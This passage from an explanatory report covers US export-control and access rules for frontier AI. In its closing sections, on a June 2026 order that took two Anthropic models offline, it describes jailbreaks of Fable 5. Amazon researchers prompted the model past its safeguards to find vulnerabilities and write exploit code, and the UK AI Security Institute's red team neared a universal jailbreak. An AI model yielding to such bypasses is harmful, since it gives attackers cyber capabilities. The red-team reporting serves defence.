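# Unpredictable national rules on access to frontier AI: security, political, legal and commercial causes, and how analysts should handle them

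## What national access rules cover and what makes them unpredictable

A national access rule is a government measure that decides who may use an AI model, who may hold a copy of it, or who may use the computing power that runs it. Governments first aimed such rules at hardware. Since 2025 some governments, above all the US government, have also aimed them at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Few countries can do this. A July 2026 article in the National Law Review put the combined share of the United States and China in the computing power behind frontier AI at roughly 90 percent. It also gave Stanford's count of notable model releases in 2025: 59 from US organizations, 35 from China and no more than eight from any other country.

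Most US access rules come under export law, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS wrote those regulations for machines, blueprints and software, and much of today's uncertainty comes from applying them to a service that answers questions over the internet.

### The layers a government can control

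A government's access rules can apply to chips, the rented use of chips, model weights, the use of a finished model, or the people who work at the developer.

BIS has widened its controls on advanced chips since October 2022 to limit what Chinese companies can train and run, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip must cross a border to reach a foreign buyer, so officials have a clear point at which to require a license. But the list of destinations covered keeps changing. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the license requirement to advanced chips bound for any country, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). BIS soon declined to enforce it. The replacement rule of November 2026 instead adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand,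 Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exemptions for certain buyers, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

A company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent time on one. The chip stays in a data center in, say, Malaysia, and the customer in China sends work to it over the network. The Associated Press, in *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), named a Singapore-based firm, Megaspeed International, that sells computing power to Chinese companies in this way. BIS used to advise that such rental fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer, a position that WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) sets beside the new one. Since 19 November 2026 an exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that gives more than a set amount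 of computing power to companies with headquarters in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The operator needs one too if it starts to serve such customers later, even with chips that it installed earlier, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out. The bureau gave its purpose in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026): to stop buyers from getting round the limits on shipping hardware. ("Super intelligence" is the name that US documents have used for AI since September 2026; it does not mean that the systems exceed humans.)

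Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model without its developer. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the AI Diffusion Rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Perkins Coie gives the threshold as more than 10^26 computing operations in training. BIS deleted the control and its entry on the US control list in November 2026.

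Most people never handle a model's weights. They use the model through an app or through a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. API use is hard to trace, because a sales platform, a coding tool or an automated agent may call the model without its users knowing which model answers. If a developer cannot tell users apart, a rule that restricts some of them can cut off all of them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person could use its two newest models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, including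 Americans.

The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, a sensitive group because they may see unreleased models, source code and test results. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, testing whether a new model can help with chemical or biological weapons could disclose controlled information to the employee who runs the test. The article also cites a report that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign staff at US labs from frontier models but dropped the idea after companies objected.

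### Closed and open models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers send requests to the model. Every request passes through servers that the developer or its cloud partners run, so the developer can cut off a customer, a country or the whole world within hours. A government that can give the developer orders can make it do the same.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. The Chinese company Z.ai did this with GLM-5.2 in June 2026, under a license that allows almost any use. US government evaluators judged it comparable overall to an American model about six months older, according to the National Law Review's July article. No order to Z.ai can recall the copies people already have, because they run on other people's machines and never contact the company. US export controls also mostly stop applying once the weights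 are published, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, excludes published software and information.

Governments cannot cut off access to open models centrally, but they still have some control over them. They can restrict the chips needed to run the models, forbid their own agencies or companies to use them, or stop domestic developers from publishing the next version. The National Law Review also warns that a company with US export obligations can break the law through its dealings with a Chinese model.

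### Licenses and foreign nationals

An exporter first checks whether its item is subject to the EAR. Almost everything in the United States or of US origin is, apart from exclusions such as published software. An item subject to the EAR needs a license only if a provision requires one because of the item, its destination, its recipient or its intended use. The exporter usually looks the item up on the Commerce Control List, whose numbered entries lead to the license requirements. Items without an entry are labeled EAR99 and can normally be exported without a license. If an item needs a license and no exception applies, the exporter files an application and BIS decides whether to approve it.

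The standard BIS uses to review license applications can matter more than whether it requires a license. For closed-model weights, the AI Diffusion Rule set a presumption of denial outside a short list of allied countries. For Nvidia H200-class chips, Commerce moved in January 2026 to case-by-case review for China, with nine required certifications, including a cap tied to US shipments. Both regimes required a license, but only the H200 regime gave a Chinese buyer a fair chance of getting one.

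BIS can also bypass the list by sending one company a confidential "is-informed" letter saying that a named item now needs a license. The June order against Anthropic took this form.

*Deemed exports*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defines a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, so an export can occur without anything leaving the country. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a green card holder (permanent resident) or a protected person such as a refugee. The BIS *Deemed Export FAQs* include tourists, students and visiting researchers. The employer normally needs a license only if it would need one to send the same technology to that person's home country. If a person has ties to several countries, BIS goes by the most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so it treats an Indian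 engineer with permanent residence in Britain as British. The June order dropped these distinctions and covered foreign persons of every nationality.

Whether using a model counts as an export is open to dispute. A deemed export requires a "release", which the regulations describe as an inspection or exchange that reveals technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a chat with a model reveals neither, since the user only sends and receives text, and that BIS wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Commerce could answer that a rival can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own on the replies, a practice known as distillation. The essay replies that the regulations exclude object code (the machine-readable form of a program) from deemed exports, even though a patient engineer can work back from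 it to the source code. That is a good argument from the text of the regulations, but it is weaker against another theory, which the essay credits to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, that a particular answer may itself be controlled technology. That theory, however, would justify controlling some answers but hardly a whole model.

### A developer's choice and a government's rule

Developers also choose to turn some customers away. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model, which is strong at cybersecurity, to a handful of partners in a program called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI runs a similar program called Daybreak. A company can widen or narrow such a program at any time, whereas a binding government rule carries penalties and the developer has to wait for officials, a court or the legislature to lift it.

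In 2026 government requests and formal rules became harder to tell apart. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) based the claim in its title on two unnamed sources, and also reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, read the report as a sign that power had shifted from the companies to the government. The official's statement and the reports of government control could both be accurate, since a request can determine who gets access without any formal approval. A request differs from a rule in the consequences of refusing it, which outsiders seldom know.

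### Four kinds of unpredictability

People call access rules unpredictable for reasons that have little to do with one another.

Some rules change often. BIS told Nvidia in April 2025 that it would need a license "for the indefinite future" to sell its H20 chip to China, but sales resumed in July. For such rules, an analyst can use the record of past changes to work out how long they tend to last.

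A rule's meaning can also stay unclear for years while its wording stays the same, so a count of amendments would miss this kind of unpredictability. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), companies believed that a 2023 ban on exporting chips "for an entity" based in China left them free to rent computing power to Chinese customers from third countries, until BIS declared in November 2026 that the ban had covered such rental from the start.

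In other cases the government does not publish the text. The White House finalized its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which models it covered. Forecasters then have to rely on leaks and the behavior of companies that have seen the document, which are weak evidence.

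A rule may also depend on an official's discretion, in which case it helps to study the official as closely as the text. Two weeks after the June order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had "determined" that certain trusted partners could use one of the two models without a license, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no interagency review of the order had taken place and that none was necessary.

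The four can occur together, and the June order combined at least three: an unpublished letter, a disputed reading of "export" and a decision in one department's hands. They can also occur separately. The control on model weights stayed in the published regulations, in precise terms, from January 2025 to November 2026, but its force depended wholly on whether BIS would keep its promise not to enforce it. The National Law Review noted in July that officials could revive it without a new rule or any notice.

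Rules that change often can still be predictable. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the threshold in the weights control would rise automatically whenever someone published a more advanced open-weight model, so an analyst could have predicted each change by watching new releases. In November 2025 BIS suspended several sentences of its rule on foreign-made products and stated that the suspension would end on 9 November 2026. The direction and legal form of the remote-access rule were easier to foresee than its date and details. Commerce promised in its regulatory plan to replace the AI Diffusion Rule by 30 September 2026 with a regulation that would take effect before public comment. The remote-access rule came in that form but took effect 50 days late. Morrison Foerster judge that the industry had expected only some of its provisions, although they see a clear long-term trend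 towards tighter controls on China.

Governments, companies and customers all have to plan around these rules. At the G7 summit in June 2026, President Macron of France warned that the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. Several countries are funding their own AI programs, though many of those build on American or Chinese models. Data center operators that already supplied significant computing power to Chinese companies when the November rule took effect had 90 days to get a license to continue. Greenberg Traurig recommends that business customers list every tool that might call a frontier model, check which foreign employees can reach it, and plan how to send the work elsewhere. It adds that moving to a substitute model may need its own compliance review, because promises to clients and rules on data may not allow the switch.

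## The legal forms of a rule and how fast each can change

How fast an access rule can change depends a good deal on its legal form. Congress may need years to pass or repeal a statute, but a BIS letter to a single company binds that company as soon as it arrives. Since January 2025, US officials and legislators have used, or tried to use, seven legal forms to decide who gets advanced chips or frontier models.

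### Statutes and ordinary regulations

A statute needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two thirds of each house to override a veto. It binds everyone it covers, including federal agencies, and anyone can read the text at every stage. Only another statute or a court can undo it. Passing a statute takes time. The Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control the use of chips over a network, had BIS's support and some backing from both parties. Representative Lawler (2026) proposed adding it to a larger bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which defined remote access to include even negligent access by a foreign person. The Act had still not become law by mid-November, as WilmerHale noted, and a bill that has not passed when a Congress ends has to start again in the next one.

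An agency makes ordinary regulations within the powers that a statute gives it. It sends important drafts to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that collects the views of other departments. It then publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and anyone may comment. The agency revises the text and publishes a final version, which usually takes effect at least 30 days later. It has to repeat these steps to remove the regulation, unless a court strikes the regulation down or Congress passes a resolution against it. Outsiders therefore get a long warning before an agency makes or removes a regulation.

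BIS seldom has to give that warning, because its governing statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts export rules from the general duty to take comments first. In January 2026, for example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the agency reviews license applications for chips bound for China. BIS issued it as a final rule without proposing it first.

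### Interim final rules

An interim final rule has the full force of a regulation from the day of publication, and the agency asks for comments afterwards. Companies may see the text only a few days before they have to obey it. BIS can end the rule just as abruptly with another rule.

The Affiliates Rule of 2025 was in force for six weeks before BIS suspended it. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties that need a license to receive US goods, and on 29 September 2025 it extended those controls to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. President Trump and President Xi met in South Korea a month later, and on 1 November the White House announced that it would suspend the rule for a year in return for Chinese concessions (Squire Patton Boggs, *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, 2025). The suspension took legal effect on 10 November (BIS, 2025),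 so exporters still had to obey the rule for nine days after the announcement.

ArentFox Schiff's *Was It a Bird?* (2025) points out that the US government shut down before anyone had added the Affiliates Rule to the online edition of the federal regulations. A compliance officer who checked that edition in October would have read the old text.

Doing nothing usually leaves a rule unchanged, but a suspension with an end date lapses unless officials extend it. According to Paul Weiss' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of Export Controls Affiliates Rule* (2025), the license requirements were to return automatically on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended the pause. BIS extended it only to 10 January 2027, according to PRIA's *Closed-Door Talks on Exporting Cutting-Edge Tech* (2026), a page on a site that summarizes federal notices. If BIS took no further action, exporters would then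 have to follow a rule that had not applied to them for more than a year.

### Is-informed letters

Several clauses in the regulations let BIS either notify companies individually, through is-informed letters, or amend the regulations for everyone. A letter binds only the company that receives it, though it may affect that company's customers most. Nobody else sees the text unless the company or an official releases it. BIS can soften or withdraw a letter by sending a second one.

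The June 2026 letter that took two Anthropic models offline for 18 days relied on the clause about military-intelligence users. Mayer Brown finds this notable because the regulations tie that clause to specific countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter covered foreign persons of every nationality. The firm accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS some factual basis for its finding of risk. Still, an outsider who had studied the clause would hardly have guessed that BIS would use it against a Canadian user, for example. The November 2026 rule on remote access added another clause of this type, which gives BIS one more ground for sending letters.

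### Executive orders, non-enforcement and voluntary agreements

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It takes effect on signature unless its text gives another date, and the Federal Register publishes it. Companies usually notice a change only when an agency carries out the order. Any later president can revoke it in a day. President Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. The AI Diffusion Rule, which Biden's officials had published as a regulation five days earlier, remained in the federal regulations for another 22 months.

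Trump's officials announced that they would not enforce that rule. Such an announcement may be no more than a press release, and officials can withdraw it as easily as they issued it. It directs the agency's enforcement staff from the same day but leaves the text of the rule unchanged, so companies are still legally required to comply.

In a voluntary agreement, a company and the government agree on some conduct, such as testing a model before its release, but neither is legally bound and either can withdraw. The agreement can start at once and its terms need not be published, as with the White House's framework for testing frontier models. How voluntary it is depends on what else the company needs from the government. Officials can also make a bargain binding by writing it into a license. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that Nvidia and Cerebras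 got licenses to supply chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates on the condition that those countries match each dollar of AI infrastructure at home with a dollar invested in the United States.

| Form | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Can outsiders read it? | When it takes effect | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Everyone it covers, including agencies | Yes, from the first draft | On the date in its text, often after years of debate | A later statute or a court |
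| Regulation after comment | An agency | Everyone within its scope | Yes, first as a proposal | Usually 30 days or more after the final text | A new regulation, a court, or a resolution of Congress |
| Interim final rule | An agency | Everyone within its scope | Yes, sometimes only days ahead | On publication, though some duties may start later | The same as above, and a suspension can take days |
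| Is-informed letter | BIS | The company that receives it | Only if someone releases it | On receipt | Another letter from BIS, or a court |
| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies | Yes | Usually on signature; companies wait for agency action | Any later order, a statute or a court |
| Announced non-enforcement | The head of an agency | The agency's own staff | Yes, as a press release | The same day | A new announcement; the old duties then apply again |
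| Voluntary agreement | A company and the government | Nobody in law | Only if the parties choose | When the parties agree | Either party leaves |

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion passed through several of these forms between January 2025 and November 2026. It began as an interim final rule, published on 15 January 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the rule took legal effect on 13 January but set 15 May, the day comments closed, as the start date for most duties. Security duties for approved data center operators were to follow in January 2026.

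The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) counts 19 low-risk destinations that could receive chips more or less freely and 25 embargoed ones, most notably China, that effectively could not receive them. Other law firms counted 18 low-risk destinations. All other countries were in the middle tier and could receive chips up to a limit.

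BIS explained in its published answers to questions that any computing power it licensed for a company in a middle-tier country would count against the country's allowance if the company had no special status. If the company then qualified as a "national validated end user", a status with its own security conditions, it would get a separate allowance and stop using up the country's. Small buyers could each receive up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power, per year without a license, according to National Law Review. The White House put that at roughly 1,700 advanced chips.

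The AI Diffusion Rule created the first control on model weights in US export law. BIS listed the control on the Commerce Control List under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, where 4 stands for computers and E for technology. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), the rule also applied US export law to the controlled weights worldwide by widening a foreign direct product rule, which lets the United States control some goods made abroad because US technology or equipment helped to make them.

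BIS never enforced any of this. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main duties began, it announced a rescission, saying in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have "stifled American innovation". According to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, chipmakers, many middle-tier countries and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had objected to the tiers, and the European Commission welcomed the change.

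The word "rescission" was premature, because BIS had told its staff not to enforce the rule and planned to publish a formal notice later. It replaced the press release three days later, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025) noted that BIS had not given a date for the replacement rule or described its content. The formal rescission came 18 months later.

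### What companies could not know in those 18 months

A distributor that sold a few thousand advanced chips to a data center in Malaysia in the autumn of 2025 would have needed a license under the regulations, but according to the press release, the requirement would not be enforced.

The distributor could not be sure that the press release protected it. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send any new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of the GAO before it can take effect, and Commerce had sent nothing. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on 12 May, concluded that the announcement was a rule. The instruction applied to every exporter and suspended duties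 that the regulations imposed, so it went beyond the routine choices agencies make about individual cases. Commerce's own claim that the announcement had a "significant positive impact" on the market supported this conclusion.

BIS did not change its position after the decision, and a company could argue that it had reasonably relied on the press release. But Pillsbury (2026) warned that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect and that the government has five years to bring a case. A sale in autumn 2025 could therefore be penalized until autumn 2030, well into the next presidential term. Pillsbury also mentions General Prohibition 10, which makes it an offense to use, resell or service an item while knowing that it was exported illegally. The distributor's customers could therefore face the same legal uncertainty.

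If the Malaysian data center belonged to a Chinese group, the 2023 ban would have covered it, because the ban depended on where a company or its ultimate parent was headquartered, not where it operated. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement to another part of the regulations, so when BIS promised not to enforce the rule, it was unclear whether the older requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that it did. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the promise did not cover the requirement because it was older than the AI Diffusion Rule. Some lawyers had told clients much the same in May 2025, but they were inferring it from what BIS had left out, and exporters waited more than a year for an official answer.

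If the data center belonged to a Malaysian firm that rented its chips to Chinese customers, the distributor was in still more doubt. BIS had earlier advised that such rental fell outside its rules. But in May 2025, according to Mondaq's compliance summary, it issued a policy statement that treated supplying chips to a data center that trains models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible military-intelligence or weapons use. BIS could also put the foreign company that did the training on the Entity List. It did not specify how much rental, or for what purpose, was too much. In November 2026 BIS clarified that the 2023 ban, which it claims had always covered rental, applies to rental where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of a data center's computing power. It added that companies in breach should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims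 about these past arrangements contestable.

Companies also had to guess what would come next. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reported that the government's regulatory agenda included a plan to rescind "portions" of the rule, without specifying which. A draft replacement had just reached OIRA, on 26 February 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, that draft would have given quick approval to shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and required advance permission for medium-sized projects. Anyone who wanted 200,000 or more in one country would have had to negotiate with the US government and invest in American data centers. In March the draft's entry disappeared from the tracking system without explanation. An official said the text had never gone beyond an early draft, although OIRA had listed it as a final rule.

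### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security released the replacement on 15 November 2026, although the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. The rule took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November, four days after companies first saw the text. Shipments already on their way could go ahead under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

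Its main new provision, section 744.24 of the regulations, requires a license to supply foreign data centers that serve companies from Macau, China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies once the supplier knows that those companies get, or will get, "more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'" of computing power. A company is covered if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in such a country.

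A chip's TPP is twice its peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips. National Law Review estimates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or five racks of the newer GB200 system, would cross the threshold, which is a small installation by current standards. That is less than half the number of chips a customer could receive without a license under the AI Diffusion Rule, although that rule counted chips shipped in a year and this threshold counts computing power that restricted companies can use. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading its Chinese customers over several linked sites.

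Suppliers have to find out who rents the chips. BIS expects them to get the data center's own checks on its customers, including their direct and indirect owners. If the data center refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the restricted use until the supplier resolves the doubt. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) adds that the control covers indirect service. For example, a Singaporean firm with no Chinese owner could bring a data center under the control by renting chips there to train or supply models for a customer in China.

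The only exclusion is for computing power used solely for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products or posts for shoppers and social media users. The supplier must report the arrangement, and systems that generate text, images or code do not qualify. BIS will judge license applications case by case. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) takes this to mean that BIS is open to granting them, but notes that the agency has not published the factors it will weigh.

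The 90 days that existing operators have to get a license end on 17 February 2027. The rule does not define the "significant" volume of service that puts an operator under this deadline, and law firms assume the threshold is the same 12 million. BIS accepts comments until 19 January, so operators must apply before they can learn whether the comments have changed the rule. The rule also does not specify what happens to an operator that applies in time but gets no answer by the deadline. It mentions only "future export restrictions".

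The separate license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whatever the buyer intends to do with the chips, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Legal 500 puts the number of countries under such a requirement at about 45, up from about 40. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports each month on what it shipped and to whom, but they get no such exemption from the data center control. The United Arab Emirates keeps the presumption of approval it received in July 2026. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, so the list of five may well grow.

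The same document finally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including the tiers, the allowances and ECCN 4E091. As the agenda's word "portions" had suggested, BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing and, more important, the provision that applies US export law to certain foreign-made chips worldwide. Without that provision, BIS would have little authority over chips made in Taiwan and installed in Malaysia.

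The rule covers computing power and does not require a license for a person in China, or anywhere else, to query a finished model. National Law Review also interprets the text as excluding data centers inside the United States, because a chip that stays in the country has not been exported. The rule can still affect model use indirectly. If a developer serves a model to Chinese companies from rented chips in Singapore, that computing power may count towards the 12 million, and the data center may turn the customer away to avoid the paperwork. To directly limit who may use a particular model, BIS would have to write another rule or send another letter.

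## How a security finding took two models offline for 18 days

The first known letter of that kind reached Anthropic on 12 June 2026, three days after the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and both models were offline that night. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Reporters have reconstructed most of these events, often relying on unnamed people close to one side. The two sides also gave incompatible accounts of how dangerous the flaw behind the order was.

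### One model in two versions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the less restricted version, only to Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the public with limits on sensitive questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Chow (2026) noted in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* that Anthropic had warned people could misuse Fable 5 to cause serious damage if it lacked those limits. The safety of the public release therefore depended on how well they worked.

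In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explained how that barrier works. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block anything that looks like a harmful cybersecurity task. Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and many users complained.

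A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past such safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behavior, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that it probably could not prevent every jailbreak, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, already had one. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes a release-day post by Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team. He wrote that his colleagues had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, getting malicious answers to single questions within hours. After two more days of testing, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps with software tools.

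Anthropic told the US government about the release several times and met no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

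But some officials had already lost confidence in Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traced this to the list of organizations with access to Mythos. The first version of the model went to 12 American partners in April, and then to about 40 more US software companies. Foreign governments and businesses wanted it too, and the administration approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to the Washington Post, one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Other news reports named the South Korean firm as SK Telecom, which denied any link with China.

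The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, some officials wanted such an order before Amazon found anything wrong with the model.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to its models through its cloud service. After the release, Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past the safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon notified Anthropic.

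On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials on another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy also stressed his worry about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models. It is unclear how much of this happened by chance. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Politico had quoted a source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios counted at least five other companies that called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

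Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, they gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down because of a "national security threat" that they did not describe. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, gave a different account. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports his claim that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" issued the order after he refused. President Trump approved the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

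The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., about a day after Jassy's call. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and its report appears in News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had to apply, "until further notice", for an individual license before any export of the models, including deemed exports. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

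Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed online.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

Lutnick wrote in the letter that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models. Bloomberg reported that he did not explain what had prompted the fear, and Harvard Law Review pointed out that he did not specify which military uses the models made possible. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said that officials had never raised Chinese access with it.

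An administration official told Axios that Mythos had reached a level of ability that no other model on the market had. Any model at or above that level would have to go through the government first, the official said, so that national security agencies could prepare their defenses.

Anthropic replied that the bypass had not released those abilities. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, described the vulnerabilities as few, minor and already known, and argued that other public models could find them without a bypass. In test results Anthropic published later, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight of the other models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw. Kimi K2.7 is an open model, so a foreign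 intelligence service could already have had a copy. If the results hold, the order did not deny such a service any ability that Amazon's report had shown in Fable 5.

Anthropic ran those tests itself, and they cover only what Amazon's researchers got out of the model. Sacks described the flaw as a break in the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. On that view, officials had some reason to worry less about the few vulnerabilities in the report than about what others might get by exploiting the same flaw.

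AISI's work gives that worry some support. Davies's team reported malicious answers and actions. Three days later Anthropic wrote that every potential jailbreak disclosed to it had produced either harmless responses or minor findings with no "Mythos-specific uplift". Both statements can be true if other models could have given the same malicious answers, but that is hard for an outsider to check. But in April AISI had found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, and no export order followed. Officials could defend the difference in treatment only by showing that Fable 5 gave access to something GPT-5.5 did not have. They told Anthropic that it did, but left the evidence out of the letter.

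Most of the security specialists who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had obtained ordinary help of the kind that defenders need. Her account is useful because few outsiders had read the report, although Anthropic chose to show it to her. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Security specialists have relevant expertise, but they also rely on models that can find vulnerabilities, so they had a stake in whether the restrictions were lifted.

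The government had fewer outside defenders, and they were more guarded. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found some factual basis for the government's fear but called a license requirement for every foreign person, whatever the country or use, "without precedent". *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, took neither side. CNAS analyst Ben Hayum wrote that every model is vulnerable in principle, so the existence of a jailbreak is unsurprising. He thought the important question was how much risk a particular jailbreak creates, and he considered that unresolved two weeks after the order.

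### Was the order political leverage?

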